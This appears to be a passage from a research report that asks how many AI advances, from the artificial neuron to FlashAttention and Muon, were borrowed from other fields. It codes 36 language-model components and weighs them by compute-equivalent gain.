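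Slow computers explain only part of the delay. Marvin Minsky, a leading critic of neural networks, objected that backpropagation typically takes 100,000 repetitions and would have been impractical in 1970. One of the 1986 example networks, which learned to recognise symmetrical patterns, was indeed shown patterns 91,200 times. But it had only 14 connections, so the whole run needed roughly ten million arithmetic steps. A large computer of the 1960s could have finished that in minutes. Researchers could have shown that the method worked on small problems, even if useful applications had to wait.

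The idea that neurons output only 0 or 1 was a bigger obstacle. When Werbos asked Minsky for support in the early 1970s, he brought recordings from a neurophysiology textbook that showed nerve cells firing in volleys of varying strength, which would justify a unit with smooth output. Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron was a 1-or-0 device. A decade later, Hinton's students refused to program backpropagation, partly on the grounds that real neurons send only bits. The neuroscience idea that made neural networks possible thus also helped delay backpropagation, the method that made them useful, though Liu suspects that bad luck mattered more.

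Hinton nearly gave up on backpropagation twice. When Rumelhart first described it, Hinton argued that it would get stuck in poor solutions. When Hinton later wrote a program to test it, he decided it had failed because the hidden units had not learned the binary code he expected, but then he noticed that the error was zero. An automated system that looked only at the error would not have made that mistake. But it could have gone on indefinitely using units that output only 0 or 1 if its designers had not included smooth units among the options.

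### The dispute over neuroscience

Hassabis and colleagues make the best-known case that neuroscience drove AI and should do so again. Their strongest evidence is the artificial neuron and the convolutional network. They also cite models that process one part of an image at a time, as eyes do, and experience replay, in which a program stores past experiences and learns from them repeatedly. DeepMind used replay in 2015 to train a program to play Atari games. In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues went further, calling neuroscience "an essential driver" of AI and arguing for more public investment in research that combines the two. They want AI systems to match animals at sensing and moving through the physical world.

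The evidence for some of these later examples is weak. Hassabis and colleagues trace dropout to the randomness of firing neurons, but the original dropout paper compares it to sexual reproduction. They also say theories of memory in the hippocampus and cortex directly inspired replay, and cite a 1995 paper as the source. But Long-Ji Lin had already introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning in 1992, to make better use of a robot's limited experience. The memory theory may have encouraged DeepMind to use replay, but it was not the origin of the method.

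Gershman objects more generally that people can't find an algorithm in recordings of neurons without a theory of what to look for. Neuroscientists took many of their theories from other fields, including models of how the senses encode signals from information theory and models of memory from statistical mechanics. He suggests using the brain to check ideas instead of as a source of them. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is a sign the engineers are on the right track.

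He discounts temporal-difference learning too much. Sutton and Barto's 1981 model was already an early version of the algorithm, yet he argues that they worked it out only between 1981 and 1990, while their animal data stayed much the same.

Recent work has not settled the matter. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), a group of students and mentors at the University of Georgia, argue in a survey that attention, pretraining and systems of several AI agents "mirror" processes in the brain. In summarizing their case, they do not claim that the inventors used the biology, so on this evidence the similarities were noticed afterward.

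Neuroscience therefore has a good claim to two founding ideas, both from before 1965, but a much weaker claim to later ones. It could still supply another important idea, but this record suggests that the burden of proof is now on people who expect one.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

In October 2024 Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that enabled machine learning with neural networks. *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) credits them with using "tools from physics" and presents their methods as the basis of modern machine learning. They did use tools from physics, but the second claim gives too much credit to the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine, since current systems depend far more on backpropagation, which did not come from physics.

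In an editorial in *Biological Cybernetics*, Fellous (2024) welcomed the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics as recognition for computational neuroscience. In *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, the physicists Berloff and Laussy described it as an award for a topic in computer science.

The dispute over credit began almost at once. Fortune (2024) reported complaints that the prize overlooked Werbos and the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari. Schmidhuber, the harshest critic, called it a prize for plagiarism in a 2025 post about the *IAIFI Research Panel* and accused the winners of republishing methods by Amari and the Ukrainian researcher Alexey Ivakhnenko without citing them. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, he argues that the Hopfield network's structure goes back to a model of magnets by Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising in the 1920s, and that by 1972 Amari had made a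 version that could learn.

Stephen Grossberg, who had built neural models since the 1950s, made a similar complaint in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*. Sara Solla, a physicist who works on neural networks, replied that he was ignoring Hopfield's 1982 paper, which had nearly 28,000 citations. But that count measures the paper's influence, and Grossberg was complaining about who had the ideas first.

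Who came first matters less for counting ideas imported from other fields. Hopfield knew the physics and used it, whether or not Amari had published a similar network ten years earlier. Earlier publication would shorten the lag between the physics and its use in machine learning, but the energy function would still be an idea from physics.

### Verdicts on the founding pieces

| Piece | Verdict | Strict | Middle | Broad |
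|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | Working import from neuroscience | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convolutional networks | Working import from neuroscience | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines | Working import from physics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backpropagation | Internal advance | No | No | No |

Rumelhart started from the Widrow–Hoff rule, which already belonged to research on learning machines, so the similarity between his version of backpropagation and control theory was seen in hindsight rather than being the source of his idea. Backpropagation will still be the most disputed of these cases, because control theorists clearly had the method first.

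A coder who credited Werbos instead could trace backpropagation to Freud's theory or to control theory. Freud's theory would count as inspiration only, which satisfies the broad rule. Werbos's training in control would not be enough, but a citation in his early work showing that he took the calculation from control theory would make it a working import under the middle rule. Backpropagation would still fail the strict rule, because these counts treat optimal control as part of optimisation.

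## Counting imports in the components of today's language models

Diffusion models, reinforcement learning and neural networks are famous cases of machine learning using ideas from other fields, so they cannot show how often this happens. Estimating the frequency requires a list that was compiled for another purpose and includes unremarkable items.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, drew up a list of this kind. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting how much compute researchers may use. (Probably not by much, since even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of the innovations.)

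Barnett went through the technical reports on two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and on the three earlier models they built on. The list contains 36 innovations that the developers either used in pretraining or credited with inspiring a change, whether or not other researchers cite them much. Llama 3 accounts for 24 of the items and DeepSeek-V3 for 17, with five in both. The procedure does not favour ideas from any particular field.

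The list covers only open models, though, so it can't be used to tell whether closed laboratories borrow more. It also covers only pretraining, which leaves out preference training and its formula from statistics. The newest item dates from December 2024. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek itself developed five of its 17 items. Most importantly for this count, Barnett ignores research lineage, so the list omits the artificial neuron and backpropagation, although every model on it depends on them.

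### The 36 verdicts

The coding in this table is this report's own, not Barnett's. The verdicts on the Transformer, byte-pair encoding, AdamW and FlashAttention are based on the original papers. The others are provisional because they rest on later descriptions and general knowledge of the methods. For an internal advance, the source listed is the closest earlier method in machine learning (ML), which is also the reason for the verdict. The two years are those of the source and of its use in ML.

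| Innovation | Main source | Source field | Years | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention in translation | ML | 2014, 2017 | Internal |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | ML | 2016, 2019 | Internal |
| SwiGLU | Gated linear units | ML | 2016, 2020 | Internal |
| Rotary position embedding | Sinusoidal position codes | ML | 2017, 2021 | Internal |
| Grouped-query attention | Multi-query attention | ML | 2019, 2023 | Internal |
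| Higher rotary base frequency | Rotary position embedding | ML | 2021, 2023 | Internal |
| DeepSeekMoE | Sparse mixtures of experts | ML | 2017, 2024 | Internal |
| Multi-head latent attention | Multi-head attention | ML | 2017, 2024 | Internal |
| Byte-pair encoding | Gage's compression algorithm | Computing | 1994, 2015 | Working import |
| SentencePiece | Byte-pair encoding | ML | 2015, 2018 | Internal |
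| Line-level de-duplication | fastText's cleaning of web text | ML | 2017, 2019 | Internal |
| Annealing on high-quality data | Curriculum learning | ML | 2009, 2024 | Internal |
| Warp specialization | Singe compiler | Computing | 2014, 2024 | Working import |
| Memory-efficient attention | Transformer attention | ML | 2017, 2021 | Internal |
| Sequence parallelism, selective recomputation | Tensor parallelism | ML | 2019, 2022 | Internal |
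| FlashAttention | Study of memory traffic | Computing | 1988, 2022 | Working import |
| 8-bit number formats | 8-bit training | ML | 2018, 2022 | Internal |
| LLM.int8() | 8-bit integer networks | ML | 2017, 2022 | Internal |
| FP8-LM | 8-bit training | ML | 2018, 2023 | Internal |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | First language model scaling laws | ML | 2020, 2022 | Internal |
| Llama 3 scaling laws | Chinchilla scaling laws | ML | 2022, 2024 | Internal |
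| GPipe | Processor pipelines | Computing | About 1960, 2018 | Working import |
| Tensor parallelism | Mesh-TensorFlow | ML | 2018, 2019 | Internal |
| ZeRO | Data-parallel training | ML | 2012, 2019 | Internal |
| ZeRO-Offload | ZeRO | ML | 2019, 2021 | Internal |
| PTD-P | Pipeline and tensor parallelism | ML | 2019, 2021 | Internal |
| Breadth-first pipeline | PTD-P | ML | 2021, 2022 | Internal |
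| Fully sharded data parallelism | ZeRO | ML | 2019, 2023 | Internal |
| Context parallelism | Ring self-attention | ML | 2021, 2023 | Internal |
| Zero-bubble pipeline | Earlier pipeline schedules | ML | 2018, 2023 | Internal |
| AdamW | Adam and weight decay | ML | 1988, 2017 | Internal |
| Fill-in-the-middle | Text infilling | ML | 2020, 2022 | Internal |
| Multi-token prediction | Blockwise parallel decoding | ML | 2018, 2024 | Internal |
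| DeepSeek's test of fill-in-the-middle | Fill-in-the-middle | ML | 2022, 2024 | Internal |
| Load balancing without an extra loss | Load-balancing losses | ML | 2017, 2024 | Internal |
| DeepSeek's multi-token prediction | Multi-token prediction | ML | 2024, 2024 | Internal |

The totals are:

| Rule | Imports | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0% |
| Middle | 4 | 11% |
| Broad | 4 | 11% |

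All four imports come from computing, and no item counts as inspiration only. Imports make up about the same share of items in both models, at three of 24 for Llama 3 and two of 17 for DeepSeek-V3.

Many of the 36 items refine others on the list, which inflates the total. Merging the two items on rotary embedding, the two on fill-in-the-middle, the two on multi-token prediction, the two on scaling laws, the three in the ZeRO family and the four on pipelines leaves 27 and raises the middle share to 15%. Adding the artificial neuron and backpropagation to the original 36 would give one strict import in 38, or 3%.

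### Byte-pair encoding

In 2015 a neural translation model typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle any others. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, solved this with a file-compression algorithm that Philip Gage published in 1994. Gage's program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes in a file, replaces it with a byte that the file does not use, and repeats.

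Sennrich and his colleagues merged characters within words instead. In one of their examples, a tiny text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters *e* and *s* appear together nine times, so the program merges them into "es". It then merges "es" with "t", and continues for a set number of steps. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in several pieces. The model can therefore process and produce words that were not in its training data.

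Sennrich and colleagues name Gage's algorithm as their source, and their finished method still repeats his merging step, so this is a clear working import. The source field is computing, since Gage wrote for a magazine for C programmers. Machine learning researchers would probably have borrowed something similar anyway. Sennrich and colleagues mention that two other researchers had just tried Huffman coding, a different compression method, on the same problem.

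### Warp specialization and pipelines

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, run their threads in groups of 32 called warps. Usually all warps run the same code on different data. With warp specialization, a programmer gives warps different jobs, so some fetch data while others calculate.

The 2014 paper on Barnett's list describes Singe. *KinetiX* (2024), a paper on a newer tool for the same work, calls Singe a compiler for combustion chemistry. Simulating a flame means tracking many chemical reactions at once, and the intermediate results can overflow the fastest memory available to a thread. Singe splits the calculation into parts and assigns them to different warps. DeepSeek used the same technique in V3, with separate warps for sending, forwarding and receiving data between chips.

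Computer scientists invented this technique to make better use of a GPU. They applied it to chemistry, but the technique itself contains no chemistry, so it is not an import from that field. Two of Singe's three inventors, Michael Bauer and Alex Aiken, now work on the same problem for AI chips. They and other colleagues report that programmers and compilers routinely use warp specialization (Soi, Yadav and colleagues, in *Optimal Software Pipelining and Warp Specialization for Tensor Core GPUs*).

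Pipeline parallelism has a similar history. If a model is too large for one chip, its layers can be spread over several, but then each chip waits while the others work. Google's GPipe splits each batch of training examples into smaller batches and sends them through the chips one after another. While the second chip works on the first small batch, the first chip starts on the next. Computer processors have handled instructions this way since about 1960.

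With *p* chips and *m* small batches, each chip is idle for this fraction of the time:

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With four chips and an undivided batch, the chips are idle 75% of the time. Splitting the batch into 16 parts reduces that to 16%. Engineers call this idle time a "bubble", a term processor designers also use. This shared term is the evidence for calling GPipe a working import, but it is weaker evidence than a citation. A few researchers had been pipelining neural networks since the 1990s, so the idea may have come to GPipe from within machine learning.

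### FlashAttention

A Transformer compares every token with every other, so a text of N tokens produces an N × N table of scores. The standard program writes this table to the GPU's main memory and reads it back several times. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the main memory transfers data at up to 2 terabytes a second. The small memory next to the arithmetic units reaches about 19 terabytes a second but holds only 192 kilobytes per unit.

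Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided storing the table by processing it in blocks that fit into the small memory. The difficulty is the softmax function, which divides each score's exponential by the total for the whole row. The program gets around this by keeping two numbers for each row, the largest score so far (m) and the total of the exponentials relative to it (ℓ). To combine two blocks, it takes the larger of the two maxima as the new m and computes

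ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) · ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) · ℓ₂

Suppose a row has scores 1 and 3 in the first block and 2 and 5 in the second. The first block gives m₁ = 3 and ℓ₁ = 1.135, and the second gives m₂ = 5 and ℓ₂ = 1.050. Combining them gives 0.135 × 1.135 + 1.050 = 1.203, the same sum the program would get from all four scores at once.

During training, the program recomputes scores when it needs them again. In one test with a GPT-2 model, this raised the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

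Computer scientists had studied this trade-off for decades. *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* (2024) lists work on it from 1981 and 1988. Dao and colleagues note that counting memory accesses had already proved critical in database joins, image processing and numerical linear algebra, and they call their two main techniques well established. Two members of the team, Christopher Ré and Atri Rudra, had earlier worked on algorithms for database joins. FlashAttention therefore counts as a working import from computing. It could instead be called internal because two Google researchers had shown six months earlier how to compute attention in pieces, though mainly to save memory.

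Three of the four imports (warp specialization, GPipe and FlashAttention) make a calculation more efficient without changing its result. Barnett marks 13 of the 36 items as mathematically equivalent in this way. Byte-pair encoding is the only import among the other 23.

### Attention and the Transformer

The Transformer is the best-known item on the list, and its central operation, attention, shares its name with a psychological concept. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to improve on earlier neural translators, which encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it and did badly on long sentences. The new model kept a separate list for each word of the original and took a new weighted average of these lists for every word it wrote. The score on the standard measure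 of translation quality improved from 17.82 to 26.75.

Dzmitry Bahdanau later described how attention came about in an account published by Turing Post, an AI newsletter. As an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory, Bahdanau first planned to move two "cursors" through the original and the translation, following a speech recognition model by Alex Graves, but this was too complicated to finish during the internship. Bahdanau then thought of letting the network learn where to put the cursor, partly from remembering English exercises at school, in which the eyes move back and forth between the two texts. The new approach worked on the first try. Bengio added the word "attention" shortly before publication.

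Bahdanau said that earlier cognitive science papers had no influence on his idea for the mechanism. Bengio told Turing Post that the group knew of earlier neural networks that attended to parts of an image, and that cognitive science had studied attention long before. The newsletter's article reports both statements and concludes that this earlier work inspired the mechanism, but Bahdanau's statement should carry more weight because the idea was his. A memory of school exercises also doesn't count as an idea from another field. Jürgen Schmidhuber claims priority for a related method from the early 1990s, but that method was also machine learning, so the dispute does not affect the count.

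*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then removed the parts of the translation model that read text one word at a time and kept attention. The other main components, such as residual connections, layer normalisation, dropout and the Adam optimiser, all came from machine learning papers. Only the Transformer's method of marking word order, with sine and cosine waves of different lengths, looks like an import from another field. The paper cites no outside source for the waves, and the model worked almost equally well when it learned its own position codes.

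### Rotary position embedding and AdamW

Most later models mark positions by rotation. Jianlin Su developed the method in 2021 in a series of Chinese blog posts, and EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* brought it to a wider audience. The program splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns it by an angle proportional to the word's position. If the angle is 10 degrees per position, the arrows at positions 5 and 3 turn by 50 and 30 degrees, a difference of 20 degrees. The arrows at positions 105 and 103 turn much further, but the difference is the same. Attention depends on the angle between the arrows, so it responds to the distance between two words, not their place in the text.

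The derivation uses complex numbers, but these are general mathematics rather than a particular result that Su took from mathematicians. The closest source is the Transformer's own wave-based position encoding. Both methods use many frequencies, and *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) gives the classic base for the rotary frequencies as 10,000, the same number as in the 2017 formula. EleutherAI also compares the rotation to light passing through a crystal plate that changes its polarisation, but it made this comparison after the method already existed.

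AdamW's link to statistics was noticed only after the method had been published. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) corrected a common mistake in how programs kept weights small. They usually added a penalty for large weights to the loss. The Adam optimiser divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradients, so it divided the penalty's effect as well. If one weight usually has gradients ten times as large as another's, the penalty shrinks it only about a tenth as fast. AdamW applies the shrinking separately, so every weight loses the same fraction at each step. This was the original form of weight decay, from a 1988 paper on neural networks. After Loshchilov and Hutter had posted a first version, another researcher, Laurence Aitchison, noticed that the same rule follows from Bayesian filtering, a statistical method for tracking a changing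 quantity. They added the explanation and credited Aitchison. Someone who read only the final version might think the idea came from statistics.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The one from DeepMind's Chinchilla project has the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many smaller training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The fit implied that developers should increase model size and data in roughly equal proportion, and that most large models of the time had seen too little text.

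Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study that Chinchilla corrected, both came from theoretical physics, where power laws are everyday tools. In their paper, they hoped for a "statistical mechanics" that would explain the regularities they found. But fitting a curve to measurements is common to all the sciences, and machine learning researchers at Baidu had already published power laws for neural networks in 2017. The physicists' training probably helped them take the pattern seriously and extend it over many orders of magnitude. This count records researchers' training separately from the source of their ideas, so both scaling laws on the list are internal advances.

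### Where a reasonable coder would differ

Thirteen verdicts could go another way. The table shows how each change would affect the totals.

| Item | Alternative verdict | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Import from information theory, as an outside field | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Warp specialization | Import from combustion chemistry | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotary position embedding | Import from mathematics | +1 | +1 | +1 |
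| Chinchilla scaling laws | Import from physics | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| LLM.int8() | Import from signal processing | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 8-bit number formats | Import from computer arithmetic | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Tensor parallelism | Import from parallel computing | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Line-level de-duplication | Import from databases | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Context parallelism | Import from supercomputing | 0 | +1 | +1 |
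| GPipe | Internal advance | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| FlashAttention | Internal advance | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Transformer | Inspiration only, from cognitive science | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | Inspiration only, from metallurgy | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Each change moves a share by just under three percentage points. If every doubtful case went the same way, the strict share could reach 14%, the middle share could range from 6% to 31%, and the broad share from 6% to 36%. No sensible coder would make all the changes, because they require partly conflicting standards. For example, a coder who credits supercomputing for context parallelism has to trace the idea back past its earlier use in machine learning, but would have to stop at that earlier use to call GPipe internal.

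The middle share is the least stable. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes context parallelism as spreading attention over chips arranged in a ring and sending data while the chips calculate. Supercomputer programmers did this long before, but by 2023 ring communication was standard in machine learning software. Many of the other internal advances in training large models also use computing techniques that machine learning had only recently adopted, so whether to count them as internal or imported is partly subjective.

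Imports from physics, biology and psychology are harder to find. Even the highest strict count, five, includes only one from these fields, and that one depends on counting the physicists' habits as an import.

### Components adopted since 2024

Barnett's list stops just before several changes to open models. The most important is probably Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in late 2024. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) reports that the large Chinese models Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5 both use it.

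Muon treats the update to a layer's weights as a matrix. Such a matrix changes the layer strongly in some directions and weakly in others, and numbers called singular values measure the strength in each. Often a few directions dominate. Muon makes all the singular values roughly equal, so that, as *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) explains, the network also learns in the rare directions. Calculating the singular values exactly would take too long. Muon instead uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications and changes every singular value *s* according to

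s ← 3.4445·s − 4.7750·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵

Five rounds of Muon's iteration turn singular values of 1 and 0.01 both into 0.70. A textbook version, s ← 1.5·s − 0.5·s³, approaches exactly 1 but more slowly, raising 0.01 only to 0.08 in five rounds. Muon's designers gave up precision for speed, since an optimiser needs only roughly equal values. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) points out that Muon's iteration still fails for directions whose singular values are small enough.

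The iteration comes from numerical linear algebra. Günther Schulz published the original version in 1933 for inverting matrices, and Åke Björck and Clazett Bowie published a version for this kind of problem in 1971. Muon would be impractical without it, so Muon counts as a working import. Numerical methods count as part of computing here, so Muon is an import under the middle and broad rules only. If Schulz's work were assigned to mathematics instead, there would be a good case for calling Muon a strict import, because it uses a particular published result and not just general mathematics.

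One could also argue that Muon is internal. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the earlier optimiser Shampoo used a related Newton iteration, and other researchers made gradients orthogonal in 2022, before Muon changed the order of the steps.

Three other components of recent open models seem to have come from within machine learning. Kimi-K2 limits attention scores by shrinking query and key weights when the scores grow too large. DeepSeek-V3.2, from 2025, uses a small scoring network to choose which earlier tokens the model attends to. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next replaces most of its attention layers with a memory updated by the Widrow–Hoff rule, which was already used in machine learning.

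Adding Muon and these three to Barnett's 36 gives five imports out of 40 (12.5%) under the middle rule and still none under the strict rule. Because these four were hand-picked, they are more useful for looking for a clear counterexample to the strict rule's count of zero than for estimating a new rate. Muon comes closest to being a counterexample, and its source is a method for calculating with matrices.

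## Weighing imported ideas by how much they improved AI

Counting advances gives each one the same weight. The Transformer is one of the 36 entries on Barnett's list, and so is RMSNorm, a method that keeps the numbers inside a network from growing too large and takes slightly less computation than earlier methods. If a few advances account for most of the progress, the share of advances that were imported is a poor guide to how much imported ideas contributed.

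Counting every advance equally can understate or overstate the contribution of imported ideas. Suppose nine advances each make training 1.1 times as efficient and a tenth makes it 100 times as efficient. If only the tenth came from another field, imports make up 10% of the advances but 84% of the progress, measured in doublings of efficiency. If only the other nine did, imports make up 90% of the advances but 16% of the progress.

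### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually measure an advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computation the old method would need to match the new one. If an old design needs 3×10^18 arithmetic operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10^18, the gain is 3.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let the gain vary with the size of the training run. If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with

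C / f(C)

where f(C) is the gain at that scale.

Successive gains multiply, so each advance's share of the total has to be calculated using logarithms. For example, a 2× gain followed by an 8× gain makes 16×, or four doublings. The first advance supplied one doubling (25%) and the second supplied three (75%).

### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and his colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran ablations on a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

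| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position embedding instead of sine and cosine waves | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of the older GELU function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05× |

The separate gains overstate the combined effect of the changes. The baseline was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time and was a leading design for language before the Transformer. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9 times. They attribute the difference to how well the parts of a modern model suit each other, which means an old part can reduce efficiency more in a new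 model than it did in the old one.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, they found that the Transformer's loss falls as C^−0.093 and the LSTM's as C^−0.067, where C is training compute. The factor by which the Transformer reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss therefore grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolated to 1.3×10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

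The other large gain came from Chinchilla scaling. Under the 2020 rule it replaced, a developer with 100 times as much compute would build a model 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text. Under Chinchilla scaling, model size and the amount of text each grow roughly tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 3.7×. Their estimate assumes that developers had followed the older rule, but for many models it is unclear whether they had.

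| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

"Everything else" consists of an estimate of 2× for mixture-of-experts models, taken from other papers, and about 1.3× for the small changes combined.

### The import share by weight

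Under the earlier coding, the Transformer, Chinchilla scaling, rotary embedding, SwiGLU and RMSNorm are all internal advances. Mixture-of-experts models also came from neural network research. The import share by weight is therefore 0% under the strict, middle and broad rules, compared with 0%, 11% and 11% by count.

The four computing imports on Barnett's list receive no weight. Gundlach and colleagues left byte-pair encoding out of the total because the evidence on tokenizers is weak. Including their estimate of 1.68× and crediting all of it to byte-pair encoding would raise the middle and broad shares to 6%. The other three (FlashAttention, GPipe and warp specialization) make chips work faster without reducing the number of operations, so they have no compute-equivalent gain. FlashAttention would show a small loss because it adds arithmetic. If the weights measured chip time instead of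 operations, and these three together made training four times as fast, the middle share would be 19%.

Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few verdicts:

| Alternative verdict | Change by count | Change by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer as inspiration from cognitive science (broad rule only) | +3 points | +72 points |
| Chinchilla scaling as an import from physics | +3 points | +16 points |
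| Rotary embedding as an import from mathematics | +3 points | +1 point |

If cognitive science gave Bahdanau the idea of attention, then outside inspiration accounts for most of the progress. Bahdanau's own account is good evidence that the idea did not come from cognitive science, but it is a single recollection, and 72% of the result depends on it.

### How far to trust the weights

The 3,360× total is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stop below 10^17 operations, so the large gains come from extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total to anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to the measurements at 10^16 operations. Better tuning of large LSTMs, which few people have attempted, might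 also narrow the gap.

The estimate of the Transformer's share is a little more reliable than the estimate of the total, but an older estimate of that share was much lower. The 2024 study behind Epoch AI's eight-month doubling time valued the Transformer at almost two years of progress, according to MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*. That is about 8×, or 21% on a logarithmic scale of the 22,000× the study found for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study for a Transformer gain of 60×, which would be 41%.

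Mixture-of-experts models may deserve more credit than a 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7× gain at 10^22 operations and another that found 20× at 10^20. Using 7× lowers the Transformer's share to 63% and raises the total to about 11,800×. The share from imported ideas stays at zero because the change only shifts weight between internal advances.

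Data may matter more than any of these designs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained models using published recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12.0× gain and better models a 3.7× gain. Most of the improvement in data came from larger collections of web pages and better ways to filter them, including classifiers trained to predict which text will help a model. These methods seem to come mainly from machine learning and neighbouring areas of computing, so counting them would further lower the share of imported ideas. The experiments were small, though, and large models may benefit less from careful filtering.

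### Gains that the measure misses

An LSTM already contains artificial neurons and learns by backpropagation, so a comparison that starts with LSTMs gives no credit to either idea. The artificial neuron is a strict import from neuroscience, but its compute-equivalent gain cannot be calculated, because a network without these non-linear units could not match an LSTM with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the gain can be undefined when the old method levels off too early. Compute-equivalent gain can therefore measure improvements to an existing method but not the ideas that made the method possible, and most strict imports are among those ideas.

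It also covers only language model pretraining. Diffusion models, the clearest recent import from physics, get no weight because they generate images. Post-training is also excluded, although Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models gained about 10× on some benchmarks. Combining that with the 3,360× would give reasoning 22% of the new total. Under the one-step rule, reasoning is an internal advance, but tracing reinforcement learning back to psychology would raise the strict share from zero to 22%.

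Diffusion also shows how hard it is to separate an idea's contribution from that of the work that made it succeed. The procedure from thermodynamics and the engineering that later made it competitive would each have been of little use alone. If removing either of two parts makes a method fail, an ablation attributes the whole gain to each part, for a total of 200%. No formula can determine how much of such a gain belongs to the imported idea.

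### How long imported ideas waited

The lag between an idea's source and its effective use in AI helps show whether imports were held up by a lack of ideas or by something else. Thirteen of the working imports traced so far have reasonably clear dates for both. Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines are left out because the physics behind them accumulated over many decades. The last column gives this report's own rough estimate of how long each idea went unused after the other necessary parts existed.

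| Import | Years | Lag | What ended the wait | Avoidable wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla–Wagner rule in TD learning | 1972, 1981 | 9 | Recognition | Up to 9 |
| Warp specialization | 2014, 2024 | 10 | A new need | Unclear |
| Artificial neuron | 1943, about 1958 | 15 | A learning rule | Unclear |
| Byte-pair encoding | 1994, 2015 | 21 | Neural translation | 1 |
| Diffusion | 1997, 2020 | 23 | Recognition, then engineering | 3 |
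| Convolutional networks | 1962, 1989 | 27 | Backpropagation | 3 |
| Dynamic programming in Q-learning | 1957, 1989 | 32 | Recognition | 11 |
| Memory traffic in FlashAttention | 1988, 2022 | 34 | The Transformer, then recognition | 5 |
| Speculative decoding | 1985, 2022 | 37 | The Transformer, then recognition | 5 |
| Trial-and-error learning | 1911, about 1961 | 50 | The start of AI research | Unclear |
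| Newton–Schulz iteration in Muon | 1971, 2024 | 53 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pipelining in GPipe | About 1960, 2018 | 58 | Models too large for one chip | Unclear |
| Bradley–Terry formula | 1952, 2017 | 65 | Deep reinforcement learning | 2 |

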